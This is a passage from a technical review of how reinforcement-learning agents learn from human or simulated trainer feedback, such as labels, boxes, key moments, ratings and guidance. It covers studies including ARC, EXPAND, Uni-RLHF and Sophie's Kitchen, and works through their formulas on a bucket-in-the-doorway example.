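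Cui and Niekum compared ARC with two other ways of asking the trainer for feedback. The random method also proposed a trajectory, but without estimating what the agent would learn from it. The active method, from earlier work by Lopes and colleagues, picked the eight states where the agent was least certain what to do and asked the trainer to demonstrate the right action in each. Cui and Niekum expected a demonstration to teach more than a label, because it shows an optimal action, while a label of "bad" only rules out an action.

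The results support this. After four rounds of questions, ARC was about midway between the random and active methods. After 12 rounds, it was very close to the active method, and ahead of it in the worlds with fewer features. In the hardest worlds, which had 48 features, ARC beat the random method by a wide margin in each round but caught up with the active method only slowly.

When Cui and Niekum instead plotted policy loss against the trainer's effort, ARC clearly beat both alternatives in the 48-feature worlds. They counted one cut, one demonstration or one label as one unit of effort, and a repeated demonstration or label as a tenth of a unit. On this scale, a round of the active method takes up to eight units and a round of ARC about two.

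The advantage therefore depends on a cut and a demonstration taking comparable effort. Even if the agent learned as much per round from ARC as from the active method, ARC would lose its lead once a cut took more than four times the effort of a demonstration. Since the agent learns less from ARC in the early rounds, the break-even point there is lower. The count also leaves out the effort of checking trajectories. A flawless trajectory needs no cuts, but the trainer has to check all eight steps to know that. Cui and Niekum argue that people find it unnatural to name the best action in a single state shown out of context, so a demonstration may also take more than one unit of effort. They could not settle this because no person took part, and they left a user study and the design of an interface for it to future work.

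In a second task, closer to robotics, a simulated robot had to learn where to place an object relative to two others on a table, with 32 features describing the positions. Cui and Niekum defined four true reward functions and ran 100 trials with each. After five rounds, ARC was ahead even when the methods were compared per round. This was partly because one of the reward functions made several actions equally good in some states, and the active method could not collect all of them as demonstrations.

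### Wrong labels

In the gridworld comparisons the trainer never made a mistake, so Cui and Niekum set α to 200. They then tested ARC with 10%, 20% and 40% label noise, in worlds with 16 features and with α at 100. Noise hurt performance, but when they tried lowering α to 50, 20 and 10 at 40% noise, they found that this could help.

The bucket example shows why α matters. With α = 10, a correct label on the doorway doubles the odds that floods matter, but a wrong one divides them by about 200. Suppose the trainer labels the action ten times and gets four labels wrong. The agent ends up with odds of more than 26 million to one that floods do not matter. With α = 1, the same ten labels leave the odds at 1.2 to 1 that floods do matter, but the agent learns very slowly.

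If most of the labels on an action are wrong, a low α only delays the mistake. With six wrong labels out of ten and α = 1, the odds are almost 3 to 1 against the truth.

Cui and Niekum describe no pattern in their wrong labels, so the errors they tested were probably scattered. A person who divides trajectories into good and bad stretches would make different errors. If the trainer places both ends of a bad stretch one step late, two of the eight labels are wrong. This 25% error rate is within the range tested, but the first bad action gets a good label every time, and the trainer misses any bad stretch that is only one step long. Cui and Niekum suggest lowering α for individual actions whose labels disagree with the other evidence. This should catch scattered errors, but it may miss labels that are always one step late, because those agree with each other.

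The simulated trainer also labels actions by their true long-term value, so it would mark the bucket at step 3 whether the flood came one step later or a hundred. A person who first sees the water at step 12 has to work out that the bucket caused it. ARC's mathematics can use a correct mark on a delayed cause, but its experiments do not test whether a human trainer would supply one.

### Rating segments and rating whole trajectories

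ARC's experiments include no comparison with a trainer who gives one label to the whole trajectory. The closest evidence for yes-or-no labels comes from simulations by Du and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, in which regret fell as the segments got shorter. Olsthoorn (2017) made the comparison directly for numerical ratings in *Segmented active reward learning*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

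Olsthoorn simulated a two-jointed robot arm that had to pass through a certain point at a certain time. The program divided each movement into four equal stretches of time. In one method, the trainer rated whole movements, and the learner had to find out which stretch mattered. In the other, the trainer rated single stretches, and the learner fitted a separate reward model to each and added up the results. Both methods used Gaussian processes, which estimate a value and its uncertainty, and asked only for ratings expected to change the robot's policy noticeably. The simulated trainer computed its ratings from the true error and added random noise.

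A harder task added a second goal of keeping the arm's tip on a level line during the last stretch. Olsthoorn ran this task twice, and the second time also told the learner how much the tip's position varied within each stretch. The table gives the averages. The last column leaves out the ratings each method needed to get started (8 for whole movements and 32 for stretches).

| Task | What the trainer rated | Distance from the point | All ratings | Ratings after the start |
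|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | Whole movements | 1.5 cm | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| Point | Stretches | 2.3 cm | 40.4 | 8.4 |
| Point and line | Whole movements | 4.2 cm | 45.1 | 37.1 |
| Point and line | Stretches | 2.0 cm | 52.2 | 20.2 |
| Point and line, with variation | Whole movements | 2.8 cm | 49.5 | 41.5 |
| Point and line, with variation | Stretches | 2.4 cm | 54.1 | 22.1 |

Rating stretches was less accurate and took more total effort when the task had one goal. With two goals, it brought the arm closer to the point and needed only about half as many ratings after the start. The differences in accuracy are uncertain because results varied widely between runs. In the first version of the harder task, the distances for whole movements had a standard deviation of 5.1 cm. Olsthoorn writes that rating stretches did better on both goals in that version, but in the thesis's figures its error on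 the line was larger, at 0.0083 against 0.0049. Rating stretches did better on both goals only when information about variation was added.

The small and mixed gain fits the theory, in which finer labels hardly help when the trainer gives numbers. It is also weak evidence about marks themselves, because the algorithm picked the stretch and the trainer only rated it. Olsthoorn found that the algorithm often kept selecting the same stretch and passed over others that needed work. One remedy Olsthoorn proposes is to let the trainer interrupt and rate a stretch they choose, which would be a mark. Olsthoorn warns that a trainer might step in too early and waste ratings on behaviour the robot was about to improve anyway.

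Olsthoorn also acted as the trainer in some runs and noticed a difficulty that the program did not have. When a person rates stretches separately, the scales have to match. If ratings run from 1 to 100 for one stretch and from 1 to 5 for another, the learner responds only to the first. A person who rates whole movements instead has to weigh two goals in a single number. The thesis tabulates hand-rated runs of the harder task, but Olsthoorn says these went unusually well, so they cannot show which method suits people better.

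Newer work gives more reason for caution about simulated ratings. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) added controlled noise to several kinds of simulated feedback. The reward models still improved during training, but the behaviour that agents learned from them suffered to different degrees, and moderate noise sometimes improved it. Testing how well the learner predicts ratings therefore can't replace testing what the agent does. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) adds that simulated feedback lacks people's systematic biases. When eight participants rated segments for that work, they used the rating scale very unevenly, and some put only one segment into a rating class.

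### Asking about one action at a time

In Anand and Saisubramanian's method for avoiding side effects, the robot asks about one action in one state at a time, so the trainer doesn't have to find the responsible action. The robot first groups states with similar features, such as cells with a vase on a carpet. In each round, it draws some states from every group and asks about them. It asks more questions in the next round about groups where the latest answers contradicted its predictions. A classifier trained on all the answers so far predicts whether each action in each state causes no, mild or severe damage. The robot turns these predictions into penalties and plans again.

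Anand and Saisubramanian simulated approval, annotated approval and several other formats in a town with grass and puddles, a room with vases, and a task of pushing a box past hazard zones. In both approval formats, the robot randomly picks which actions to ask about.

| Format | What the person does | Result when used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an action | Needed many answers |
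| Annotated approval | Also grades the damage | Similar to plain approval |
| Correction | Watches the robot and replaces bad actions | Avoided side effects with the fewest answers |
| Demonstration | Shows a safe action, which the robot compares with its own | Less effective than correction |
| Ranking | Picks the safer of two actions | Less effective than correction |

Grading the damage made little difference. Either kind of approval worked much better when combined with corrections, but combining the two kinds of approval with each other still took many answers to learn how severe the damage was. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in the box task and after them in the vase task.

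Because nobody can know the best order in advance, the robot picks a format f in each round by the highest score:

score(f) = ψ(f) / (V(f) · C(f)) + √(log t / (n(f) + ε))

Here ψ is the probability that the person answers in that format, C is the effort the answer takes, t is the number of the round and n is how often the robot has received that format. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely received, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. V measures how much the robot's predictions still differ from the person's answers. Anand and Saisubramanian call V the information gain, although a larger V lowers the score.

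Averaged over 100 trials, this method caused no more damage than the alternatives, which included always using the lowest-cost format and choosing states at random. Anand and Saisubramanian say that the robot's task performance did not suffer substantially. But in the vase task in the paper's first version, the average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 54 for one that knew the true penalties. The robot apparently made longer detours than it needed to.

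### When an answer is immediate and accurate

These results depend on the assumption that feedback, when given, is immediate and accurate. Anand and Saisubramanian keep this assumption in the 2026 journal version, which adds a study with 30 people and a robot arm.

The simulations are designed so that harm immediately follows the action that causes it. Driving over grass damages it at once, and a vase breaks when the robot hits it. The box task comes closest to a delayed cause, because the robot can prevent damage by wrapping the box before it reaches a hazard zone, so the missed opportunity comes before the harm. The person still only has to reject pushing an unwrapped box through the zone. The robot's state description records whether the box is wrapped, so the robot can work out by planning that it should wrap the box first.

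A person who is asked whether the robot may put a bucket in a doorway doesn't need to remember what happened, but does need foresight. Someone who doesn't think of the door will wrongly say yes without hesitation.

The simulations cannot show how much such errors would matter, because the simulated person chooses somewhat randomly among safe actions but never makes a mistake. The robot's features also record exactly what determines the damage. In the vase task, they are whether there is a vase and whether the floor has a carpet, which gives three kinds of state to ask about. A flat in which a bucket is harmless in most places but harmful in one doorway would take many more questions. An 8×8 grid with four moves has 256 combinations of square and move. A robot that had to find one bad combination among them, and could not generalise between them, would need about 128 random questions on average,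 whereas a trainer who knows what went wrong could mark the action once.

The journal version adds a rule that lets the robot stop asking once its predictions agree closely enough with the person's answers. In simulation, this reduced the number of questions with little added damage. The rule makes accurate answers even more important. When the answers are accurate, close agreement means that the robot has learned which actions do harm, but a robot can also reach close agreement and stop asking because the person has approved the bucket in the doorway every time.

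## Simulated trainers who mark objects and image regions

A trainer can judge the right step without showing the robot what was wrong with it. Suppose the trainer correctly calls step 3 bad. The camera image from that step shows the bucket and the doorway, but also a table, a rug and a lamp, and the trainer's judgment doesn't identify which of them made the action a mistake. The robot would learn this from enough examples, but a box around the bucket and the doorway provides the information immediately.

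In *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) developed EXPAND, a method that learns from such boxes. They presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. The trainer looks at a recorded run, calls an action good or bad, and boxes the parts of the image that matter for the decision. In their example, a self-driving car brakes at a stop sign, and the trainer approves of the braking and boxes the sign.

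### How a label changes the agent's preferences

EXPAND builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the last four frames and estimates a Q-value for every action. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value. It learns from the game's reward in the standard way, by moving each Q-value towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. After every fourth episode, the trainer gives feedback on the latest trajectory. The program stores this feedback and trains the network on it alongside the rewards.

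The trainer's label acts on the advantage of the judged action, measured here against the agent's favourite, the action it currently rates highest. The advantage should be zero for a good action and negative for a bad one. The advantage loss is a penalty for getting this wrong:

good label: loss = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a)

bad label: loss = Q(s, a) − (Q(s, a₂) − m) if a is the favourite, otherwise 0

Here a is the judged action, a* is the favourite, a₂ is the best other action, and m is a margin of 0.05. Training lowers the loss, so a good label closes the gap between the judged action and the favourite, and a bad label pushes the judged action below a₂.

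Guan and colleagues describe the margin as the distance by which a bad action must trail the top-ranked action. Their formula doesn't quite enforce this, because the loss drops to zero as soon as the bad action is no longer ranked first, even if it trails by only 0.001. The second formula would have to apply until the gap reached 0.05 for the margin to work as described.

### Blurring what the trainer left out

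The boxes enter through altered copies of the image. If everything that matters is inside the boxes, blurring the rest should change neither the agent's choice nor its Q-values. EXPAND makes five copies of each judged state, with blurs of different strengths:

copy = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ G(x)

In this formula, x is the image, G(x) is a blurred version of it, and M is 1 for pixels inside a box and 0 for pixels outside. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

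Guan and colleagues print a formula that looks like the reverse of this, x ⊙ (1 − M) + G(x) ⊙ M. They also define M as 1 inside the boxes, so the printed formula blurs the boxes and keeps everything else sharp. They explain that they use this mask to blur the relevant regions and the inverted mask to blur the irrelevant ones. The losses use only images with the irrelevant regions blurred, and inverting the mask in the printed formula gives the earlier one.

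EXPAND applies the advantage loss to the copies as well as to the original, so an action the trainer called bad should also look bad when the surroundings are blurred. A second penalty, the invariance loss, compares the Q-values themselves:

L_I = average over copies and actions of (Q(s, a) − Q(copy, a))²

The total feedback loss is then

L = L_A(original) + L_A(copies) + 0.1 · L_I

where L_A(copies) is the average over the copies. A shorter workshop paper of the same title, by Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020), gives a reason for the small weight on L_I. A network could bring this loss to zero by giving every action the same Q-value in every state, and it would then have learned nothing.

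To see how the terms add up, suppose the robot is at step 3 and can put the bucket in the doorway or against the wall. The doorway is nearer to the table, so the robot slightly prefers it. The trainer labels the doorway bad and draws boxes around the bucket and the doorway. For simplicity, the example uses only one blurred copy.

| | Q(doorway) | Q(wall) | Advantage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 − (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.10 |
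| Blurred copy | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 − (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.25 |

The invariance loss is (0.10² + 0.05²)/2, or 0.00625, and the total is 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.000625, or about 0.35. Suppose a few rounds of training bring the values in the original image to 0.54 for the doorway and 0.58 for the wall. The robot would now choose the wall, so the label has no further effect on the original image. But if the values in the copy are 0.62 and 0.56, the loss there is still 0.11. The robot's preference still depends on something outside the boxes, perhaps the rug, and training on the copy continues to correct this. Without the boxes, training on this label would have stopped, and the robot might have gone back to the doorway in a room with a different rug.

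The blur is fairly mild. The images are 84 by 84 pixels and the filters 5 or 11 pixels wide, so a small dot disappears but a large object remains recognisable. In the workshop paper, Guan and colleagues write that changing whole objects, for instance by moving the other passengers in a taxi game, would be better but is very difficult even in simulation.

### Five games

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a taxi game and four Atari games, with five runs of each method. In Pixel-Taxi, a taxi must find the right passenger among several coloured dots and take them to a destination. The positions change every episode, so the agent cannot just memorise a route. The researchers cut each episode of Enduro, a car-racing game, to 1,000 steps, and in Montezuma's Revenge the agent only had to solve the first room.

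In the simulated trainer, an already trained agent decided whether each action was good, and a hand-written program drew the boxes. The table compares EXPAND with two methods that use good and bad labels without boxes. One is DQN-TAMER. The other, "plain feedback", trains the same agent as EXPAND with only the advantage loss.

| Game | What the program boxed | Result with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Taxi | Taxi, right passenger, destination | Near-optimal play with 35% fewer samples |
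| Pong | Both paddles and the ball | Near-optimal play with 35% fewer samples |
| Enduro | Player's car, lanes, cars ahead | A score above 60 after 80,000 steps, against 120,000 for DQN-TAMER |
| Asterix | Player, nearby enemies and targets | Much higher score than DQN-TAMER, and better than plain feedback |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Player and nearby objects such as the key, monster and ladders | Much higher score than DQN-TAMER, but level with plain feedback |

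The 35% reduction applies both to steps in the game and to answers from the trainer. The second reduction follows from the first, because the program requests feedback at fixed intervals.

An answer with boxes also takes more work than one without. Replacing 100 plain answers with 65 marked ones saves the trainer effort only if a marked answer takes less than about 1.5 times as much work as a plain one. The experiments with simulated trainers cannot measure how much work marking takes a person, because a program draws the boxes.

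The simulated trainers also give far more answers than one person would by hand. In the workshop paper, Guan and colleagues count about 30,000 labels with boxes for Pixel-Taxi and just under 40,000 for Pong, where plain feedback took over 60,000. These counts are consistent with one label for every step of every fourth episode. A person who labels a stretch of video needs fewer answers because each covers many frames, but the labels are placed less precisely.

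The simulated trainer attaches each label directly to the action it judges, so the results show what a box adds when the agent already knows which action was good or bad. This may help explain the result on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to reach a key by a long sequence of moves past ladders and a monster. Doing things in the right order may be harder there than noticing the right objects. Guan and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it's also possible that so much of the room matters that the boxes exclude little.

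In the workshop paper, Guan and colleagues also check whether the agent uses the boxed regions. They take a published measure of how much a region influences the choice of one action over the others, and subtract its average for bad actions from its average for good ones. In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, this score rose sooner with EXPAND than with feedback alone. They add that a higher score does not guarantee better play.

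### Why the boxes helped

EXPAND uses the blurred copies in two ways, for an advantage loss and for an invariance loss. Guan and colleagues removed each in turn, and with either one alone the agent still learned clearly faster than with plain feedback. It learned fastest with both. They also tried 1, 5 and 12 copies per state in Pixel-Taxi and Pong, and more copies helped only slightly.

Altered copies of images often improve learning because they give a network more varied data, even when no one has marked anything. To test whether this explained the benefit of blurring, Guan and colleagues tried two alterations that ignore the boxes, again only on states the trainer had judged. One blurred the whole image, and the other shifted it by up to four pixels by padding and cropping it. Neither helped, and in some games they made the agent worse, so the benefit came from the trainer's information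 about where to blur.

Two other ways of using the same boxes also did badly. The first trained the agent to attend to the regions the trainer had marked. Its network had an attention layer, which produces a map of the pixels the network relies on, and training penalised the squared difference between this map and the boxes. This agent did not learn a usable policy in any of the five games. Guan and colleagues suspect that matching the boxes conflicted with earning reward.

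In the second, a separate network learned to predict the boxes, so that the agent had them even in states the trainer had never seen. The program used each prediction as a mask to filter the image before the agent received it. This beat plain feedback in Pong but made the agent worse in the visually more complex games. A wrong prediction removes information that the agent needs when it acts. EXPAND avoids this problem because it uses the boxes only during training, and the trained agent sees the whole image.

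These comparisons are fair in that every method received the same kind of boxes. They are less conclusive about the general ideas behind the two losing methods, which come from supervised learning, where a network learns from fixed examples. Guan and colleagues adapted both for agents whose data changes as they learn, and a different adaptation might work better.

### Faulty boxes

The boxes in these experiments were always right, since the program knew where every relevant object was. The appendix has tests of the number of copies and the type of blur, but none with missing, misplaced or badly drawn boxes. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) provides some encouraging evidence from image models, where one way of training with boxes was highly robust when the boxes were few or noisy. But that method rewards a model for using the boxed region,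 which is closer to the attention approach that failed for agents than to EXPAND's blurring.

EXPAND's formulas show which errors should matter most. A box that is too large does little damage. If the trainer boxes the entire image, the invariance loss is zero because nothing gets blurred and each copy is identical to the original. The advantage loss counts twice, but the agent otherwise learns as it would from plain feedback, so the box wastes the trainer's effort without teaching the agent anything false.

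A box that leaves out the cause is worse. Suppose the trainer correctly calls step 3 bad but boxes only the bucket. The doorway then lies in the blurred area, and EXPAND trains the robot to judge the action the same way however blurred the doorway is. The robot may come to avoid putting buckets down anywhere, including against the wall. If the trainer does this every time, the error doesn't average out, so it would be sensible to tell trainers to box anything that might matter.

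### Where, but not when

A box shows where to look in an image, but not when the mistake happened. With a human trainer, EXPAND applies each label and its boxes to the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds before the trainer responded, on the assumption that the same objects matter throughout that period.

Suppose the trainer watches the bucket episode at normal speed, presses "bad" as step 12 ends and boxes the overturned bucket. Although the box marks the right object, the label applies to the wrong actions, those at steps 11 and 12, so the robot learns to avoid wiping the table, much as it did with a delay window and no box. Ordinary Q-learning cannot assign the blame to step 3 either, because it passes only rewards back to earlier steps, and the robot's reward function has no term for water on the floor.

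The trainer can fix the timing with the replay controls, which let them pause, change the speed and step back through the frames. If they replay the episode at half speed and press "bad" exactly as step 3 ends, the window covers less than a second of the robot's behaviour, all of it within step 3. The label and the boxes then apply to the responsible action. But the trainer found that action by searching the recording, without help from the boxes.

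In principle, an algorithm could use the box to help with the search, by following the overturned bucket backwards through the recording to the last time the robot touched it, which was step 3. EXPAND's interface already tracks objects from frame to frame so that the trainer doesn't have to redraw every box, but EXPAND doesn't use the tracks to move the judgement to an earlier step. The method would find step 3 because the robot handled the object that caused the harm. It would fail if the robot's mistake had been to leave the door unlatched and the trainer boxed only the bucket.

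### Boxes and key moments in Uni-RLHF

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built *Uni-RLHF*, a platform for collecting feedback on agents from many people online. In the box format, a detector outlines the objects in an image, and the annotator deselects those that don't matter. In the key-moment format, which they call keypoint feedback, the annotator watches a recorded segment and marks the important timesteps.

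Neither format includes a judgement, so in the earlier notation the annotator sends the pointer p without h. The platform has a separate format for ratings such as good, average or bad, but each rating applies to a whole segment. Yuan and colleagues chose to have segments rated because they were concerned that judgements on single states could make an agent greedy for immediate reward. A trainer who wants to call step 3 bad would therefore have to combine formats, and Yuan and colleagues leave learning from several formats at once to future work.

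Yuan and colleagues define the box format and suggest how to train with it, but report no experiment. They propose training one network to turn an image into a map of what matters, then giving the agent this map alongside the original image. The design follows *ViSaRL*, in which Liang, Thomason and Bıyık used human saliency annotations to raise an agent's success rate on four simulated robot tasks. Yuan and colleagues also mention multiplying the image by the map, which is close to the filtering that hurt agents in EXPAND's tests. An agent that receives the map as an extra input can still use image details that the map misses.

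They did test the key-moment format, in two simulated mazes. Their instructions asked online workers, rather than a program, to mark turns and other key movements. A network g then learned to predict, for each state, the nearest marked state, by reducing

Σₜ ‖g(sₜ) − s_key‖

which is the distance between the prediction and that marked state, summed over all timesteps. (The printed formula has a minus sign in front, which would reward bad predictions and is presumably a slip.) The agent received the prediction as a subgoal, and Yuan and colleagues trained it on fixed recordings with a standard offline algorithm. The table shows average scores over three runs and their standard deviations, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert 100.

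| Maze | Without key moments | With key moments |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 59.5 ± 36.3 | 131.7 ± 33.3 |
| Large | 97.1 ± 25.4 | 150.6 ± 60.2 |

The gain in the medium maze is large even allowing for the spread, but with only three runs the result in the large maze is uncertain. It is also unclear how much the human marks contributed, because Yuan and colleagues compared the agent with one that had no subgoals. A program that placed subgoals at every corner might have done just as well.

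More importantly for disapproval, their algorithm treats a marked moment as a state the agent should reach. If the trainer marked step 3 of the bucket episode, the network would give the robot "bucket in the doorway" as a subgoal. The same mark can mean "do this" or "this was the mistake", and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two without a judgement from the trainer.

### When looking is the action

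Some newer agents choose where to look as part of their task, so marking a region can also be a way to judge their actions. *AgentIAD* (2025) describes a system that inspects industrial products for defects and can zoom in on parts of an image. During reinforcement learning, it earns more reward the more its chosen area overlaps a reference box, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 10 by 10 pixels and the agent's is 5 pixels too far to the right, they share 50 of the 150 pixels they cover, an overlap of one third.

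The overlap is tied to a particular zoom, so no time passes between the action and the mark. However, the reference boxes come from known defects or from rough guesses at where a human inspector would look. They exist before the agent acts, so nobody has to watch the agent and point out its mistake.

*HaPRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that answer questions about large images by looking at one part after another. Training on the final answer alone can reward a faulty search that happens to end in the right answer. HaPRL therefore scores each attempt against a record of how a person searched the same image, from a collection of more than 1,000 annotated examples. An early phase of this scoring made later training on final answers produce 6.7 times as much improvement. The person's search is a reference for good behaviour and, as in AgentIAD, the person doesn't judge the agent's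 own steps.

*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) aims to remove the human marks altogether. It describes manual saliency annotation as slow, expensive and error-prone, and uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to pick out the important objects. It then uses the resulting maps to train agents that imitate demonstrations. The same approach could save a trainer who gives disapproval much of the work of drawing boxes. But a model given only the task of cleaning the flat has no information that singles out the doorway, which the trainer who found the water would know to box.

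## Experiments in which people trained agents with marks

A simulated trainer boxes an object because it matters to the action just judged, but people don't always use marks that way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) let 18 people train a virtual robot and click on an object to show what a reward was about. They report that many players used the click to point out what the robot should do next.

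### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

Sophie is the robot in a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. The kitchen has a shelf, a table, an oven and five objects: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. Sophie can turn left or right, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. To bake a cake, she has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the run with a reward of −1. The game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each.

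Players trained Sophie with the mouse. Dragging up or down set a reward between −1 and 1, and releasing the button sent it, while Sophie kept acting. Pressing the button on an object made the reward specific to that object. The instructions told players this click meant "Sophie, this is what I'm talking about". Thomaz and colleagues recorded the clicks, but Sophie's learning algorithm did not use them and treated every reward as feedback on the whole situation. The experiment therefore shows what people meant by their marks, but it did not test what an agent could learn from them.

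All but one of the 18 players taught Sophie to bake the cake. For 8 of them, fewer than half of their marks fell on the last object she had used, whereas most would have if they had been explaining their feedback on her latest action. This doesn't prove that those players were thinking ahead, because a player who blamed an earlier action would also have marked a different object.

A second count separates the two explanations. Thomaz and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 players gave positive rewards to the bowl or tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. An empty bowl on the shelf isn't an achievement, so the researchers read this praise as guidance to use the bowl next. In interviews, many players said they used object rewards to show Sophie which object she should or shouldn't turn to. Others said they hadn't understood what the object rewards meant to her.

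This is good evidence about praise but weaker evidence about disapproval, because the second count covers only positive rewards. On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive, and most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. The instructions may also have contributed. They called the messages feedback, but "this is what I'm talking about" could also introduce a hint.

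People also use disapproval to warn against actions that haven't happened yet. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* discusses a child and a dog who have done nothing wrong but get strong negative feedback for what they seem about to do. The paper redesigns TAMER to accept feedback on intended actions as well as past ones, so that a robot can learn to avoid a catastrophe without first causing it.

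Many of Sophie's players tried object rewards early on, then gave them up. They said these rewards did not seem to work, and they were right. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, so the players had not tired of giving feedback in general. A trainer may therefore stop marking if marks have no visible effect, even when the algorithm is using them.

### When a warning is treated as blame

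Suppose Sophie's algorithm did use the clicks, and applied each reward to the last action that involved the marked object. Sophie picks up the eggs and turns to the oven. The player expects her to put them in, so he or she clicks on the eggs and sends −1, meaning "don't put those in there".

Sophie learns by Q-learning, which updates the value of an action like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 · [r + 0.75 · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

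Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If all values start at zero, a reward of −1 lowers the value of one action to −0.3. Without the click, that action is turning to the oven with the eggs in hand, which Sophie should avoid. The click makes the feedback worse, because the action is then picking up the eggs, which Sophie has to do for every cake.

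Praise can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Sophie picks up the bowl and then puts it back on the shelf. The player clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "take it again". The last action involving the bowl was putting it back, so the value of that action rises to 0.3, and Sophie becomes more likely to leave the bowl where it is.

These errors would not cancel out over many runs. People tend to warn about an object when the agent is about to misuse it, so the blame would keep falling on whatever the agent had done correctly with that object before.

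Sometimes a warning and blame point to the same action. If the trainer in the bucket example clicks on the bucket at step 4, while the door is still shut, they may mean "move that". An algorithm that looks for the last action involving the bucket will correctly blame step 3. But if the trainer clicks on a vase that the robot is about to knock over, the robot's last action involving the vase may have been dusting it, in which case the algorithm would wrongly blame the dusting.

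### A separate button for guidance

In a follow-up, Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate control for guidance. Players could still reward Sophie for what she had done, and could also right-click an object to direct her attention to it before her next action. The follow-up compared 11 players who had this control with 17 who did not.

| Average per player | Without guidance | With guidance | Reduction |
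|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% |
| Actions | 816 | 368 | 55% |
| Failed runs | 18.9 | 11.8 | 38% |

Guidance roughly halved the number of training runs, but it did not make each run safer. Dividing average failures by average runs gives a failure rate of about 66% without guidance and 81% with it. Players with the guidance button had fewer failures only because they needed fewer runs. On average, they needed about 14 fewer runs, with about seven fewer failures and seven fewer successes.

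In the follow-up, guidance narrows Sophie's choice of what to try next, so she spends less time on random exploration. It gives her no information about which past action deserved a reward, so the study doesn't test whether marks help an agent assign blame. It is relevant to marking because people have a use for both guidance and feedback on past actions, so an interface with only one pointer will receive a mixture. *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Suay and Chernova, 2011) also separates rewards for past actions from guidance for future ones when training a robot.

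### Forty people in the same kitchen

In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), Senft, Baxter and colleagues rebuilt the kitchen and had 40 people train Sophie both with rewards plus guidance and with a method called SPARC. In SPARC, Sophie looks at the object or location she is about to use and waits two seconds. If the person does nothing, she goes ahead and the action earns a reward of 0.25. If the person chooses another action, she does that instead, and it earns 0.5. Each person trained her three times with each method, and half started with SPARC.

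Only 12.5% of the participants taught the whole recipe with rewards and guidance, while more than half taught it without any failures during training by their last session with SPARC. In the first session, the median teaching time was 16.3 minutes with rewards and guidance and 9 minutes with SPARC. Participants also found SPARC less demanding, and 38 of the 40 preferred it.

The success rate was much lower than in the original experiment, where 17 of 18 players succeeded. Senft and colleagues point out that their participants knew less about machine learning, and that many did not reward correct actions consistently. Their algorithm, unlike the original, also did not pass rewards back to earlier steps. The reward for a finished cake therefore could not teach Sophie to put the bowl on the table, and trainers had to reward every necessary step. Guidance was also more limited than SPARC's commands,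 since people could not use it to send Sophie to another part of the kitchen.

With SPARC, no one has to work out which past action was responsible, because Sophie announces each action before taking it. A rejected action receives no negative reward. But the trainer has to foresee the harm within two seconds. A trainer who doesn't think of the door will let the robot put the bucket down, and SPARC will reward the robot for it.

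### Scrolling back through a battle

In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010), ten people trained an agent to play the strategy game Wargus. The agent controlled five soldiers against five enemies and repeatedly chose which enemy each soldier should attack. The battles moved too fast for people to judge actions as they happened, so they watched a recorded battle, paused it, scrolled back and forth, and marked actions as good or bad.

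Users could mark any action available to a soldier at that moment, including ones it had not taken. A user might mark the chosen attack as bad and another as good, both disapproving of the choice and correcting it. The agent then practised on its own before the next round of marking.

The agent's policy gives each action a probability based on 27 hand-written features, such as the health of the target. For a state the user has marked, let π(good) be the total probability that the policy gives to the actions marked good, π(bad) the same for those marked bad, and π(unmarked) the rest. The probability of choosing an action that the user would accept is then estimated as

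A = (1 − ε⁺) · π(good) + ε⁻ · π(bad) + δ · π(unmarked)

The noise parameter ε⁺ is the chance that an action marked good is not acceptable, and ε⁻ is the chance that an action marked bad is acceptable. δ is the chance that an unmarked action is acceptable. The loss is the sum of −log A over all marked states, so training raises A.

In their experiments, Judah and colleagues set both noise parameters to 0 and δ to 0.5. The loss for each state then becomes, apart from a constant,

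−log(1 + π(good) − π(bad))

(The paper omits the minus sign here, although its general formula includes it.) States without marks don't affect the loss, so the absence of a mark doesn't count as approval.

Suppose the bucket robot's policy at step 3 gives a 50% probability to the doorway, 30% to the wall and 20% to carrying the bucket further. The trainer marks the doorway as bad and marks nothing else. A is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the loss is 1.39. If the robot stops choosing the doorway, A rises to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.69, regardless of how often it chooses the wall or carries the bucket further. If the trainer also marks the wall as good, the loss reaches zero only when the robot always chooses the wall.

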